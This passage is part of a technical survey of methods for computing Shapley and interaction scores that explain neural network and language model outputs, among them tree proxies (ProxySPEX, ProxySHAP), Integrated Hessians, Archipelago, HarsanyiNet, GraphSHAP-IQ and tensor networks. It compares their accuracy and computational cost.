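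ProxySPEX found redundant groups of near-identical images, whose joint effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects. It also found images that were more useful together, often from different classes. For one car, Butler and colleagues describe a group of a low sports car, a boxy yellow truck and a red delivery vehicle with a horizontal stripe. The evidence for these interpretations is mostly visual, and retraining without the selected groups would test them more directly.

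### Computing interactions from the leaves of a tree

A tree of depth d has up to 4^d Fourier coefficients, because it has up to 2^d leaves and each leaf can contribute to 2^d sets. The limit is 4,096 at depth six and about a million at depth ten. In May 2026, Thies and colleagues avoided this growth with ProxySHAP, which computes Shapley, Banzhaf and several other interactions directly from the leaves.

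Each leaf has a value c and two sets of variables: R, which the mask must keep, and L, which it must hide. The leaf contributes c to the output if the mask meets both conditions and 0 otherwise. Its contribution to the Shapley interaction of a set S is zero unless all members of S are in R or L. Otherwise it is

(−1)^u · c / [(a + b + 1) · C(a + b, a)],

where u is the number of members of S in L, a is the number of variables in R outside S, and b is the number in L outside S.

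In the small tree above, take the leaf that keeps "never" and masks "fails", with c = −0.5. Its function has two AND effects: −0.5 for "never", and +0.5 for the pair, which cancels the first effect when "fails" is also present. For the pair, u = 1 and a = b = 0, so the formula gives (−1) · (−0.5)/1 = +0.5. For "never" alone, u = 0, a = 0 and b = 1, which gives −0.5/2 = −0.25. This matches the Shapley value computed from the two AND effects, −0.5 + 0.5/2. The other leaves work the same way:

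| Leaf | Value | Pair | "Never" | "Fails" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "never" masked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "never" kept, "fails" masked | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| both kept | 2.5 | +2.5 | +1.25 | +1.25 |
| Whole tree | | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |

The exact scores for the network are 4, 1 and 1.

For a given set of inputs, the calculation takes one pass through the tree. Most sets need no calculation because their members never occur together on a path from the root to a leaf. A tree of depth ten has at most 1,024 leaves with at most 45 pairs each, so calculating all pairwise interactions takes at most about 46,000 updates. In tests on nine datasets, Thies and colleagues found that their extraction method was typically between two and more than 10,000 times as fast as the Fourier method. The Fourier method was slightly faster only for third-order interactions in very shallow trees on some large datasets.

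ProxySHAP can therefore use the entire tree, whereas ProxySPEX discards small coefficients to keep the later steps manageable. This matters when the effect is spread across many small coefficients. On one insurance dataset, a version of ProxySPEX that kept enough coefficients to account for 99.9% of their total squared size still dropped more than 48% of them, and its estimates hardly improved.

### When correcting the proxy helps

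ProxySHAP can also correct the proxy's error. The interaction scores of a sum are the sums of the scores, so

score for the network = score for the proxy + score for the residuals,

where the residuals are the network's outputs minus the proxy's predictions. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, used this identity for single-variable scores. They estimated the last term by weighted averaging, as SHAP-IQ does with the outputs themselves. Thies and colleagues extended the method to interactions.

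In the example, the residuals over all eight masks add 1 to the score of "never" and "fails", which raises the tree's estimate from 3 to the correct value of 4. If only a sample of masks is used, the correction replaces the tree's fixed error with a random one. When masks are drawn as in the worked example for SHAP-IQ, a single residual contribution has a variance of 7.5, compared with 14 for the original outputs. The uncorrected tree has a squared error of 1, and the corrected tree has an expected squared error of 7.5/m after m new masks, so the correction helps only if m is at least 8.

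The same trade-off exists in real problems, but the variance can be much larger. According to the earlier bound for Shapley interactions, it can grow as n^(k−1) for sets of k variables. Thies and colleagues therefore recommend the correction mainly when there are fewer than about 30 variables, or when the number of masks is far above n^(k−1). With 100 variables, n^(k−1) is 100 for pairs, 10,000 for triples and a million for sets of four.

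Their tests on 32 tabular datasets fit this rule. With 35,000 masks, the correction improved estimates of pairwise Shapley interactions for up to 90 variables. For triples, it made the estimates worse above about 30 variables, even with many masks. For pairwise Banzhaf interactions, it stopped helping at around 35 variables. The correction also takes time, because it gives almost every possible set a non-zero score.

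Using the same masks for the fit and the correction also keeps the estimate too close to the proxy's score, because the trees have already reduced their errors on those masks and the residuals are too small. If the trees reproduced every sampled output exactly, the correction would be zero, even if they predicted other masks badly.

Witter and colleagues solve this with cross-fitting. They divide the masks into ten parts, fit ten proxies, each on nine parts, and correct each proxy with the tenth. This makes the estimates unbiased. With trees as proxies, cross-fitting was more accurate than reusing all the masks in 90 of 112 comparisons, but took 2.6 to 9.9 times as long. Thies and colleagues found that using separate masks for fitting and correction made interaction estimates worse, but they split the sample only once, which left fewer masks for each step. Cross-fitting avoids most of that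 loss and may be the better choice for interactions too.

### Tests on 54 datasets and on CLIP

Thies and colleagues ran ProxySHAP on 54 datasets, with 30 explained inputs for most of them. It had lower error than the sampling methods, except that KernelSHAP-IQ was better for pairs on a few datasets with around 30 variables when it had enough masks. ProxySHAP also had lower error than ProxySPEX for both pairs and triples. Both methods used the same default trees in that comparison, although ProxySPEX normally tunes its own, so the comparison tests the extraction and correction steps more than the complete methods.

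The tree settings made a large difference. By default, the proxy has 100 trees of depth six. For datasets with more than 1,000 variables, 2,000 trees of depth three gave much lower error at every budget. Shallow trees also worked well with few masks, and deeper ones became useful as the number of masks grew. A linear model with explicit interaction terms sometimes did as well as the trees but became impractical with many variables or high-order interactions.

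For CLIP, the researchers explained 200 image-caption pairs with about 60 to 72 variables each, using between 1,000 and 100,000 model calls. They ranked the variables by importance, then added or removed them in that order and measured how quickly the score rose or fell. ProxySHAP gave better rankings for its computing time than either ProxySPEX or the regression method designed for this task. The residual correction did not improve the results, and it made the calculation take about ten times as long.

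### Does the explanation describe the network or its proxy?

These interactions belong to a set of trees, which may work quite differently from the network. This is less of a problem here than for some other uses of proxies, because interactions are defined only by a model's outputs on masked inputs. If the trees matched the network on every mask, they would have exactly the same interactions, even if they computed the outputs in another way, so what matters is how far their outputs are from the network's.

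Testing the proxy on new masks limits how wrong its Fourier coefficients can be, because their squared errors add up to the proxy's average squared error. If the outputs have a variance of 1 and the proxy has an R² of 0.9, that total is 0.1, so no single coefficient can be off by more than 0.32. But a pair's Banzhaf interaction is four times its coefficient, so it could be off by up to 1.26. An error that large is unlikely, because the proxy's entire error would have to fall on one pair, but a high R² does not rule it out. The limit is looser still for AND interactions and for Shapley interactions, which give more weight to masks that keep very few or nearly all variables.

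Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* that a proxy's scores may stay wrong even with unlimited masks if the proxy cannot represent the network's function. Witter and colleagues note the same weakness in ProxySPEX. They report that ProxySPEX does better than KernelSHAP at estimating Shapley values with up to about five masks per variable, but worse with more.

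Fumagalli and colleagues use ProxySPEX only to choose which sets to include, then fit the sets' coefficients to the network's outputs in a weighted regression. Their method, OddSHAP, needs only sets of odd size, since sets of even size do not affect Shapley values. The regression gives the exact Shapley values once it includes every mask, even if the proxy chose the wrong larger sets. The table shows the mean squared error of three methods with roughly 100 masks per variable.

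| Data | Variables | Trees alone | Trees with residual correction | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 14 | 0.00036 | 0.000031 | 0.000046 |
| Images | 16 | 0.000046 | 0.000010 | 0.000013 |
| Crime statistics | 101 | 5.3 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

Residual correction reduced the error on all eight datasets in the study, by a factor of 1.4 to 12. This is strong evidence that uncorrected trees leave a real error and that correction can remove much of it for single-variable scores. *ShapleyOG* (2026) applies the same restriction to a different proxy, a Gaussian process, which is a flexible statistical model of an unknown function. Neither method estimates interactions, which also depend on the even-sized sets.

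*CUBE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) estimates pairwise interactions without a proxy. It uses masks in which every combination of two variables occurs equally often, and it pairs each mask with its opposite. This design cancels single-variable effects exactly from the pairwise estimates, and the remaining errors average out to zero over random versions of the design. The estimates are therefore unbiased without assuming sparsity or hierarchy. However, they cover only pairwise Banzhaf interactions, and their error depends on the size of the network's other even-order effects.

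### Explaining tree models with trees

Tree proxies have an unfair advantage when the explained model also consists of trees. Suppose such a model splits on whether a person's income is above a threshold. For one person and one baseline value, the split can be dropped if masking income doesn't change which branch is taken, and otherwise it becomes a split on whether income is masked. The value function is then a sum of trees over the mask, which is the kind of function the proxy can represent. Averaging over several baselines only adds more trees.

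Thies and colleagues acknowledge this bias. The model they explain is a set of boosted trees in 24 of their 54 datasets, including every one with more than 35 variables, because exact interactions are easy to compute for tree models but not for large neural networks. Witter and colleagues similarly used neural networks below 30 variables and random forests above.

ProxySHAP kept its advantage on the other models, which include image classifiers, graph neural networks and TabPFN, a neural network for tables. It also did well on artificial functions of 70 and 90 variables, but these were sums of a few AND effects, which suit trees. DistilBERT, tested on film reviews of 14 tokens, was the only language model for which the estimates could be compared with exact interactions. For longer texts, the evidence comes from the ProxySPEX experiments, which measured how well the trees predicted the model's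 outputs on masked text but could not check the individual interactions.

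## Using a network's weights, gradients or architecture

The sampling, coding and proxy methods use only a network's outputs on masked inputs. An analyst who also has the weights, or knows how the layers connect, can sometimes rule out interactions before running the network, or compute many of them in a single run.

### Ranking sets from the learned weights

Two variables can interact only if their signals meet in some hidden unit, because a network simply adds up contributions that never meet. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions From Neural Network Weights*, used this fact to build Neural Interaction Detection, which looks for meeting points in the first hidden layer. For a unit u and a set of variables S, the strength is

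z(u) · (smallest absolute weight from any member of S to u).

The factor z(u) is an upper limit on how strongly the output can depend on the unit. It is the product of the absolute weights along each path from the unit to the output, summed over all the paths. If a unit has z = 2 and weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for three variables, the interaction between the first two has a strength of 1.6, and the interaction among all three has a strength of 0.2.

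At each unit, the algorithm considers only the set of two variables with the largest weights, then the top three, and so on. With 100 variables and 140 units, this gives at most 13,860 candidate sets. The algorithm then adds up each set's strengths over the units where it was a candidate. A variant scores every pair of variables instead.

None of this requires masked inputs. On ten artificial functions, the pairwise rankings averaged an AUC of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Additive Groves, a method that compares regression trees, averaged 0.87 and took far longer.

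But large weights can cancel in later layers. Consider two hidden units whose outputs the network subtracts:

max(a + b, 0) − max(−a − b, 0) = a + b.

Both units combine a and b, so the method assigns the pair a strength of 2, although the result is a plain sum. The method also tends to wrongly merge three linked pairs, as in ab + ac + bc, into one interaction of all three variables.

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021) also point out in *Explaining Explanations* that Neural Interaction Detection works only for feed-forward networks, so it cannot handle convolutions or self-attention, and that it can give different rankings for two networks that compute the same function. The rankings describe the network as a whole, so they don't show which interactions matter for a particular sentence.

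### Second derivatives between the baseline and the input

Janizek and colleagues proposed a method for individual inputs called Integrated Hessians. It builds on Integrated Gradients, the method that Li and colleagues used to rank image patches, which follows a path from the baseline to the input. Its score for one variable is itself a function of the input, so one can apply Integrated Gradients to that score again and find how much a second variable contributes to it. For two different variables i and j, input x and baseline r, this gives

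Γ(i, j) = (x(i) − r(i)) · (x(j) − r(j)) · ∫∫ αβ · H(i, j) dα dβ.

H(i, j) is the second derivative of the output with respect to the two variables at the point r + αβ(x − r), where α and β run from 0 to 1. Each variable also has a score with itself, which includes an extra first-derivative term. All the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅).

Integrated Hessians scores differ from AND interactions. Suppose the output is the product of two variables, both equal to 1 with a baseline of 0. Neither variable has an effect alone, and the AND interaction is 1. Integrated Hessians assigns 1/4 to each variable's interaction with itself and 1/4 to the pair in each order, so half of a purely joint effect appears as two separate effects. For a product of three such variables, it gives nine scores of 1/9, which don't show that all three variables are necessary.

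Janizek and colleagues approximate the integral with a sum over sample points. They found that about 50 points were enough for most problems and fewer than 300 for all of them. Networks with ReLU units are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, and the method would give zero for every interaction. The researchers therefore replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth function of similar shape, without retraining. More smoothing reduces the number of points needed but makes the explained function differ more from the original.

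The researchers tested the method on DistilBERT with the sentence "this movie was not bad". The model classified the sentence as positive with high confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A simpler convolutional network classified it as negative and had mostly negative interactions, such as one between "movie" and "bad". The example usefully shows what pairwise scores can reveal about a real language model. However, the method uses points between two embeddings, which usually don't correspond to any word, and never runs the network on a sentence with a word removed.

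*Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) extends the idea to three variables by applying the attribution step three times, which requires a third derivative for every triple of variables.

For large language models, even storing the second derivatives is difficult. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens with 4,096 numbers per embedding, the matrix has about 17 trillion entries. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, avoid building this matrix by computing its product with random vectors. They applied the method, which returns one score per token, to models such as LLaMA and Qwen2.5. Its second-derivative term uses only the part of the matrix that relates a token's embedding to itself, so it measures curvature and not interactions between tokens.

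The same kind of product could give pairwise scores. Multiplying the matrix by the difference between one word's embedding and its baseline shows how that word interacts with every other word at one point on the path. Scoring all 4,950 pairs in a 100-word prompt would therefore take 100 products per point, or 5,000 to 30,000 in total. Each product takes a few times as much computation as an ordinary run. This is feasible for a large transformer if the analyst has the weights and enough memory for second derivatives.

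### Archipelago tests each pair in two contexts

A second derivative also has a discrete version that needs no gradients: the four-output difference Δ used by the interaction indices. An exact index averages this difference over all contexts. Archipelago, from Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, in *How does This Interaction Affect Me?* (2020), uses only two:

strength(i, j) = ½ · [Δ with all other variables kept]² + ½ · [Δ with all other variables masked]².

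Δ is the pair's AND interaction when the other variables are masked, and the sum of all AND interactions that contain both variables when the others are kept. Because many pairs share the same masks, computing both values for every pair of n variables takes n² + n + 2 model calls when n is at least 5, or 10,102 calls for 100 words.

The method then merges overlapping pairs into separate groups and scores each group by v(group) − v(∅). In the double-negative example, "never" and "fails" have a difference of 4 in both contexts, and the other two pairs have a difference of 0. The groups are therefore "never fails", with a score of +2, and "impress", with +1. The scores add up to the correct output of 3. The +2 is the total effect of the phrase, not the interaction between its words. Janizek and colleagues emphasise this distinction and compare their method only with Archipelago's pair test.

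Testing a pair of words in only two contexts can miss an interaction. Suppose the pair has no effect alone, but adds 1 to the output when a third word is present and subtracts 1 when a fourth is present. Both differences are zero, because the pair does nothing alone and the two larger effects cancel on the intact input. The method may still find the four words through other pairs. Tsang and colleagues assume that contexts with some of the other words kept and some masked rarely matter. In their tests on BERT and the image classifier ResNet152, adding a third context changed the strongest pairs relatively little.

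Merging pairs into groups is a more serious limitation. If 100 of the 4,950 pairs among 100 words passed the threshold at random, about 80 words would end up in one group. The researchers avoid this in their illustrations by using only the three strongest pairs for text and the five strongest for images.

For BERT, the group scores correlated at 0.84 with people's ratings of the same phrases, compared with 0.79 for the next best method. For ResNet152, the scores identified the image regions belonging to the predicted class with an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.79 for the next best method. Both comparisons use only each method's highest and lowest 10% of scores. They also measure agreement with human judgement, which may differ from how the network makes its predictions.

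### HarsanyiNet builds the interactions into the network

*HarsanyiNet*, by Chen and colleagues, takes a different approach: a network in which every hidden unit is an AND interaction. Each unit has a set of child units in the layer below, and the children of first-layer units are input variables. The baseline value is zero. To calculate a unit's value, the network

1. adds up the children's values, multiplied by learned weights,
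2. sets the result to zero if any child is zero,
3. sets any negative result to zero.

Let R(u) be the set of all input variables that lead to unit u through its children. If a mask keeps every variable in R(u), all the children have the same values as on the intact input, and so does the unit. If the mask hides any of these variables, at least one first-layer unit becomes zero, and the second step passes that zero upwards until it reaches u. Variables outside R(u) have no influence. The unit's value on a mask S is therefore

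z(u) if R(u) lies within S, and 0 otherwise,

where z(u) is its value on the intact input. This is exactly the behaviour of a single AND effect.

The network's output is a weighted sum of all its units, with direct connections from every layer. If w(u) is a unit's weight in that sum, the interaction I(S) is the total of w(u) · z(u) over the units with R(u) = S. The Shapley value follows from sharing each effect equally among its members:

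Shapley value of i = Σ over units u with i in R(u) of w(u) · z(u) / |R(u)|.

The double-negative example needs four units. Three first-layer units respond to "never", "fails" and "impress", each with a value of 1, and their weights are −1, −1 and +1. A second-layer unit has the units for "never" and "fails" as children, a value of 1 and a weight of +4. The output is 3, and the Shapley value of "never" is −1 + 4/2 = 1. One run on the intact sentence gives all of these numbers, so no masked runs are needed. Masking "never" would set its unit and the second-layer unit to zero and give the correct output of 0.

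With M units and n variables, the extra arithmetic takes at most about n·M steps, which is negligible compared with the run itself. The network learns during training which children to use. It also uses a smooth, tanh-based version of the second step, which makes training easier. Since tanh(0) = 0, a zero child still switches the unit off completely, so the result remains exact.

Chen and colleagues compared HarsanyiNet with two versions of ShapNet, an earlier network designed to produce its own Shapley values. The shallow version computes exact values but allows interactions among only a few variables. The deep version allows interactions among more variables, but its values are no longer exact. The errors in the table are root mean squared differences from the true Shapley values.

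| Data | HarsanyiNet accuracy | Shallow ShapNet accuracy | Deep ShapNet accuracy | HarsanyiNet error | Deep ShapNet error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.16% | 40.18% | 93.85% | 0.00000012 | 0.891 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 89.34% | 20.48% | 73.51% | 0.00000007 | 0.409 |
| Census income | 84.57% | 84.14% | 84.72% | 0.00000002 | 0.412 |
| TV news | 82.20% | 79.72% | 82.46% | 0.00000006 | 0.239 |

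HarsanyiNet's errors are rounding errors. For the images, the researchers checked the errors on 12 randomly chosen foreground variables, leaving the rest unmasked, because the full inputs have too many possible masks to test. The variables were positions in an early feature layer, not pixels.

The main drawback is lower classification accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ordinary convolutional networks often exceed 95%, so the network with exact explanations makes about twice as many mistakes. The restriction to AND effects may contribute. The version for tables has 300 units, so it can use at most 300 different interactions, too few to describe the shared effect of ten substitutes exactly.

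HarsanyiNet computes exact Shapley values only for its own outputs. A company with an ordinary trained network would have to replace it or train a HarsanyiNet to imitate it. With an imitation, the Shapley values would be exact for the imitation but, as with tree proxies, not necessarily for the original. The baseline is also part of the design, so the analyst can't try another one without changing the network.

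*Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks* (2025) describes a stricter design that allows only pairwise interactions. Its Shapley values can be computed from one order of the variables and its reverse, which takes about 2n masked runs for n variables. Each variable in a pair comes last in one of the two orders, where it is credited with the whole interaction effect, and first in the other, where it is credited with none. Averaging the two gives each variable half the effect, as the Shapley value requires.

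### Graph networks rule out most sets in advance

Some architectures limit which variables can interact. A graph neural network processes graphs, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. In each layer, every node combines its own information with that of its neighbours. After two layers, a node's internal description depends only on atoms at most two bonds away.

The algorithm GraphSHAP-IQ, introduced in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025), uses this limit. It requires the final steps of the network to be linear, such as averaging the node descriptions and taking a weighted sum. The output is then a sum of local functions, one for each node. Each local function depends only on the inputs in its node's neighbourhood, so an AND interaction can be non-zero only if all its members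 lie in the neighbourhood of a single node.

The algorithm lists all the sets that fit into at least one neighbourhood and runs one mask for each, keeping only the nodes in that set. Every subset of a listed set is also on the list, so these outputs are enough to calculate the remaining interactions exactly. For a simple chain of 30 atoms, the numbers are:

| Layers | Largest neighbourhood | Model calls | Calls without the restriction |
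|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 atoms | 116 | about 1.07 billion |
| 2 | 5 atoms | 432 | about 1.07 billion |
| 3 | 7 atoms | 1,600 | about 1.07 billion |

For a fixed number of layers, the number of calls grows only in proportion to the length of the chain. Real molecules have branches and rings, which make the neighbourhoods larger. Muschalik and colleagues needed 7,693 calls for one example with 30 atoms. On a dataset of molecules that may cause genetic mutations, the typical saving was about 100,000-fold with one layer but only 100-fold with three.

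The method assumes nothing about the sparsity or order of interactions within a neighbourhood. In a molecule with 21 atoms, the largest positive interaction was among the six carbon atoms of a benzene ring, the structure the network had learned to detect. A pairwise method would have spread this effect over 15 pairs.

The savings disappear when one node connects to all the others, since its neighbourhood then contains the entire graph. They also depend on the network's final steps being linear. When the researchers replaced these steps with a small neural network, accuracy was similar, but interactions appeared between atoms that did not share a neighbourhood. For very large neighbourhoods, GraphSHAP-IQ can limit the order of the interactions it computes, but this gives approximate results.

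### Compressing the table of outputs

A tensor network exploits a more general kind of simple structure in the 2^n outputs than low interaction order or local connections. It replaces the table of outputs with many small tables, linked in a chain or tree, and multiplies them together to recover any entry. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2025) introduces TN-SHAP, which fits a tensor network to a model's outputs and computes interactions from it.

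The rank of the links determines what the network can represent. Suppose we split the variables into two groups and arrange the outputs in a grid, with a row for each mask of the first group and a column for each mask of the second. The rank is the number of independent row patterns needed to build the grid. If the two groups don't interact, two patterns are enough, one for the second group's effect and a constant one that shifts it up or down. Stronger dependence between the groups can require more patterns. With 100 variables in a chain and a rank of 16, the small tables hold about 51,000 numbers.

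Unlike sparsity, low rank doesn't depend on whether one writes the outputs as AND effects, OR effects or Fourier coefficients. A single AND effect and a parity function both have rank 1 across every split, and an OR effect has rank 2, however many variables they involve. A function with arbitrary interactions between all 4,950 pairs of 100 variables has a rank of at most 52. However, one still has to find a low-rank description from a limited number of model calls, and low rank doesn't make a single AND effect on ten words any easier to notice in random masks.

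Once fitted, the surrogate can be evaluated with words that are only partly present. If every word except "never" is present to a degree t between 0 and 1, adding "never" in the double-negative example changes the output by −1 + 4t. This is a straight line, so its values at t = 0 and t = 1 (−1 and 3) determine it. Its average over all t is 1, the Shapley value. With n variables, the curve is a polynomial that n points determine, and its coefficients group the contributions by context size.

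The table shows how many surrogate evaluations are needed to compute one score. These evaluations require no further model calls. Here ε is the surrogate's largest error on any mask.

| Score | Evaluations | With 100 variables | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variable | 2n | 200 | 2ε |
| One pair | 4(n − 1) | 396 | 4ε |
| One set of k variables | 2^k · (n − k + 1) | 784 for k = 3 | 2^k · ε |

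The time for each evaluation grows as a power of the rank. The method must also solve a small system of equations, which takes about n² steps for a single variable or a pair. All 4,950 pairs would take about two million evaluations. The error bound has limited practical use because measuring ε would require running every mask.

In tests on artificial functions, setting the rank too low affected larger interactions most. With rank 3, the R² was 0.96 for single variables but only 0.74 for triples. With rank 5, it was at least 0.99 for both.

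The results on trained networks are mixed. Heidari and colleagues tested their method, TN-SHAP, on small three-layer networks with 8 to 10 input variables, using about 250 model calls to fit one surrogate for 100 similar inputs. On diabetes data, the cosine similarity with the exact scores (1 is a perfect match in direction) was 0.99 for single variables, 0.64 for pairs and 0.14 for triples. KernelSHAP-IQ had similar accuracy for pairs with 1,000 calls per input but took about nine times as long, even counting TN-SHAP's share of the fitting time. Neither result is impressive for a problem with at most about 1,000 masks. The tests with 50 and 100 variables used artificial functions that depended on only a tenth of the variables.

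*TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) gives the tensor network the same shape as the input graph, so distant atoms can interact only through the links between them. On molecules, its Shapley values had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the exact ones after as few as 50 model calls. Unlike GraphSHAP-IQ, it doesn't need linear final steps or access to the model's internals. However, it assumes that little information has to cross each link, and long-range interactions may require a higher rank.

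Converting a neural network exactly into a tensor network would avoid the fitting error, but computing exact Shapley values would still be hard in general. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) proved in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* that the computation is tractable for binarized neural networks of fixed width. Without a limit on width, it remains hard even for networks with a fixed number of layers. This is discouraging for large language models, whose layers are thousands of units wide.

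### Large transformers and models behind an interface

In a transformer, attention connects each token to all the others, or to all earlier ones in a model that writes text from left to right. The position that predicts the next token can therefore depend on the whole prompt after a single layer, so GraphSHAP-IQ's rule would exclude no sets. Restricting attention to nearby tokens would not help much, because the prediction comes from one position and all tokens within its reach can still interact.

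| Method | What it needs | Existing large transformer | Model behind an interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Interaction Detection | Weights of a feed-forward network | No | No |
| Integrated Hessians | Second derivatives | Pairs only, with enough memory | No |
| Archipelago | Outputs on masked inputs | Yes | Yes |
| HarsanyiNet | Training a new model | No | Only as an imitation |
| GraphSHAP-IQ | Local connections, linear final steps and masked outputs | No saving | Only for a suitable graph network |
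| TN-SHAP | Outputs on nearby and masked inputs | Possible, but tested only on small networks | Possible |

Integrated Hessians is therefore the only one of the six methods that gains much from access to an existing transformer's internals, and it scores only pairs of inputs. Archipelago works on existing transformers because it treats them as black boxes, so it is a direct alternative to sampling methods and tree proxies.

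Black-box methods can still be impractical if the interface returns text without probabilities. The analyst then has to generate many answers to each masked prompt and count how often the chosen one appears. If the true probability is about one half, 100 answers per mask give a standard error of 0.05. A pairwise difference combines four such estimates, so its standard error is 0.1. Reducing that to 0.01 would take 40,000 answers for one pair in one context.

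## What one explanation costs under each method

For a 100-word prompt with one target token and a model whose probabilities the analyst can read, the methods described so far need from about a thousand to 10^30 model calls to produce an explanation. They do not all return the same thing.

The attention-head study by Butler and colleagues gives a measured time that can be used to convert these calls into minutes. A model with 8 billion weights took 1.7 seconds to process 120 questions on one H100 GPU, which is 14 milliseconds per question, or about 70 runs per second. The hypothetical network in the first section was 14 times as fast.

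| Method | Model calls | Time for the calls | Extra computation | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every mask | 1.3 × 10^30 | 6 × 10^20 years | Fast transform | None | Every interaction |
| Ten chosen words | 1,024 | 15 seconds | 30 to 60 seconds on a CPU | The other 90 words can stay fixed | AND and OR interactions among the ten |
| Regression on pairs | 1,000 to 100,000 | 14 seconds to 24 minutes | Least squares with 5,051 unknowns | Larger interactions matter little | A score for every word and pair |
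| SPEX | 31,488 | 7 minutes | Decoding of 768 bins | Few large Fourier coefficients, of low order | About 100 coefficients |
| ProxySPEX | 1,300 to 5,300 | 19 to 75 seconds | Fitting of boosted trees | Sparsity and hierarchy | About 200 coefficients |
| LASSO | 1,300 to 5,300 | 19 to 75 seconds | Sparse linear fit | Words act separately | At most 100 single-word scores |
| KernelSHAP | 4,000 | 57 seconds | Linear regression | None, given enough masks | 100 Shapley values |

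The figures for ten words come from *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*. Thies and colleagues tested the range for pairs on captioned images with 60 to 72 variables. The lower end of that range is too small for 100 words, because a unique solution needs at least 5,051 calls, or 72 seconds. In SHAP-IQ's worst case for pairs, a standard error of 0.1 would require 22,300 calls, or about five minutes.

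Analyzing ten chosen words takes the fewest calls only if the analyst doesn't care about the other 90. Each subset of ten contains 45 pairs, so covering all 4,950 pairs takes at least 110 subsets. Those need 112,640 calls, more than any other feasible row of the table, and the fixed context against which pairs are measured would differ between subsets.

For ProxySPEX, fitting can take longer than the model calls. Butler and colleagues try 18 combinations of tree depth, number of trees and learning rate, each with five-fold cross-validation, which means fitting about 195,000 trees. At a millisecond per tree, that would take more than three minutes, compared with 75 seconds of model time for the largest budget in the table. ProxySHAP's default settings avoid this search, and Thies and colleagues show an explanation of the image-text model SigLIP-2 that used 2,048 calls.

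A larger network increases the time for model calls but not the time for fitting trees. If each call takes ten times as long, SPEX needs 74 minutes for its calls and ProxySPEX needs 3 to 13 minutes. Explaining 100 prompts with the 8-billion-weight model would take about 12 hours of model time with SPEX, and between half an hour and two hours with ProxySPEX.

### Single-word scores at the same budget

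An analyst who only wants to know which words matter can use LASSO or KernelSHAP. Kang and colleagues compared them with SPEX on inputs of 64 to 127 variables, giving each method the number of masks SPEX needs at that length. Their version of LASSO was LIME, which gives more weight to masks that hide few words. The table shows R² on new random masks.

| Data | SPEX | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
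| Film reviews | 0.87 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
| DROP | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| HotpotQA | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

KernelSHAP's R² can be negative even when its Shapley values are correct. Shapley values must add up to the difference between the intact and fully masked outputs, but their definition doesn't require them to predict the output for half-masked text well. In the double-negative example, they predict an output equal to the number of words kept, which gives an R² of −0.14. Subtracting 1 from every prediction raises R² to 0.43 without changing the three Shapley values.

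That 0.43 is also the best any linear model can do in the example. The squared Fourier coefficients of the single words add up to 0.75, out of a total variance of 1.75, and a linear model cannot explain the rest. LASSO stops improving because more masks can only bring it closer to this limit.

For a review of 100 words, LASSO quickly approaches the highest R² a linear fit can reach. Suppose that limit is 0.66 and the interactions act like random noise on the linear fit. An ordinary least-squares fit with 100 unknowns would then reach an R² of about 0.49 with 300 masks, 0.63 with 1,300 and 0.65 with 5,300. After about a minute of model time, further calls help only a method that can represent interactions.

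SPEX, by contrast, can use only 32 bins per grouping with 5,300 calls and 100 variables. Kang and colleagues found an average of 118 coefficients in reviews of 64 to 127 words. With that many coefficients, a given one would start out alone in its bin about 2% of the time, so the decoder would have very few isolated coefficients to start from. In tests by Butler and colleagues, SPEX became competitive with LASSO in predicting outputs only at the larger budgets.

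Whether the extra accuracy is worth the extra model calls depends on the task. On HotpotQA, SPEX explains only 10 percentage points more of the variance than a linear model, and a linear fit with a small fraction of the calls would probably do nearly as well as LIME did. On DROP, the linear model misses 70% of the variance, so a ranking of single words leaves out most of how the network's output changes when words are masked.

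### One list of coefficients, many scores

The conversions that turn SPEX's coefficients into Shapley values and AND interactions also exist for the other common indices, and Butler and colleagues add one for OR interactions:

OR interaction of T = −(−2)^|T| · Σ over sets S that contain T of (−1)^|S| · F(S), for non-empty T.

Another score, called influence, is the sum of F(S)² over all sets S that contain a given variable. It equals a quarter of the average squared change in output when the variable switches between kept and masked.

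In the double-negative example, all the numbers below follow from four coefficients: −0.5 for each word and 1 for "never" and "fails" together.

| Score | Never | Fails | Impress | Never and fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Banzhaf | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| AND only | −1 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| OR only | 3 | 3 | 1 | −4 |
| Influence | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 | not defined |

The rows measure different things. Shapley and Banzhaf values are the same for all three words. Influence is five times as high for "never" and "fails" as for "impress", because masking either of them sometimes changes the output by 3, while masking "impress" always changes it by 1. An analyst with only the Shapley values would need the stored outputs, or else new model calls, to notice this difference.

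The conversions take almost no time. A coefficient on five words affects only the Shapley values of those five, so 118 coefficients on at most five words each require fewer than 600 additions. But any errors in the list carry over to every score.

### Do interactions make Shapley values cheaper?

Modelling interactions may help even someone who wants only single-variable scores. RegressionMSR, the residual-correction method of Witter and colleagues, can use either a linear model or boosted trees as its proxy. Only the trees can represent interactions, so comparing the two versions shows how much the interactions help.

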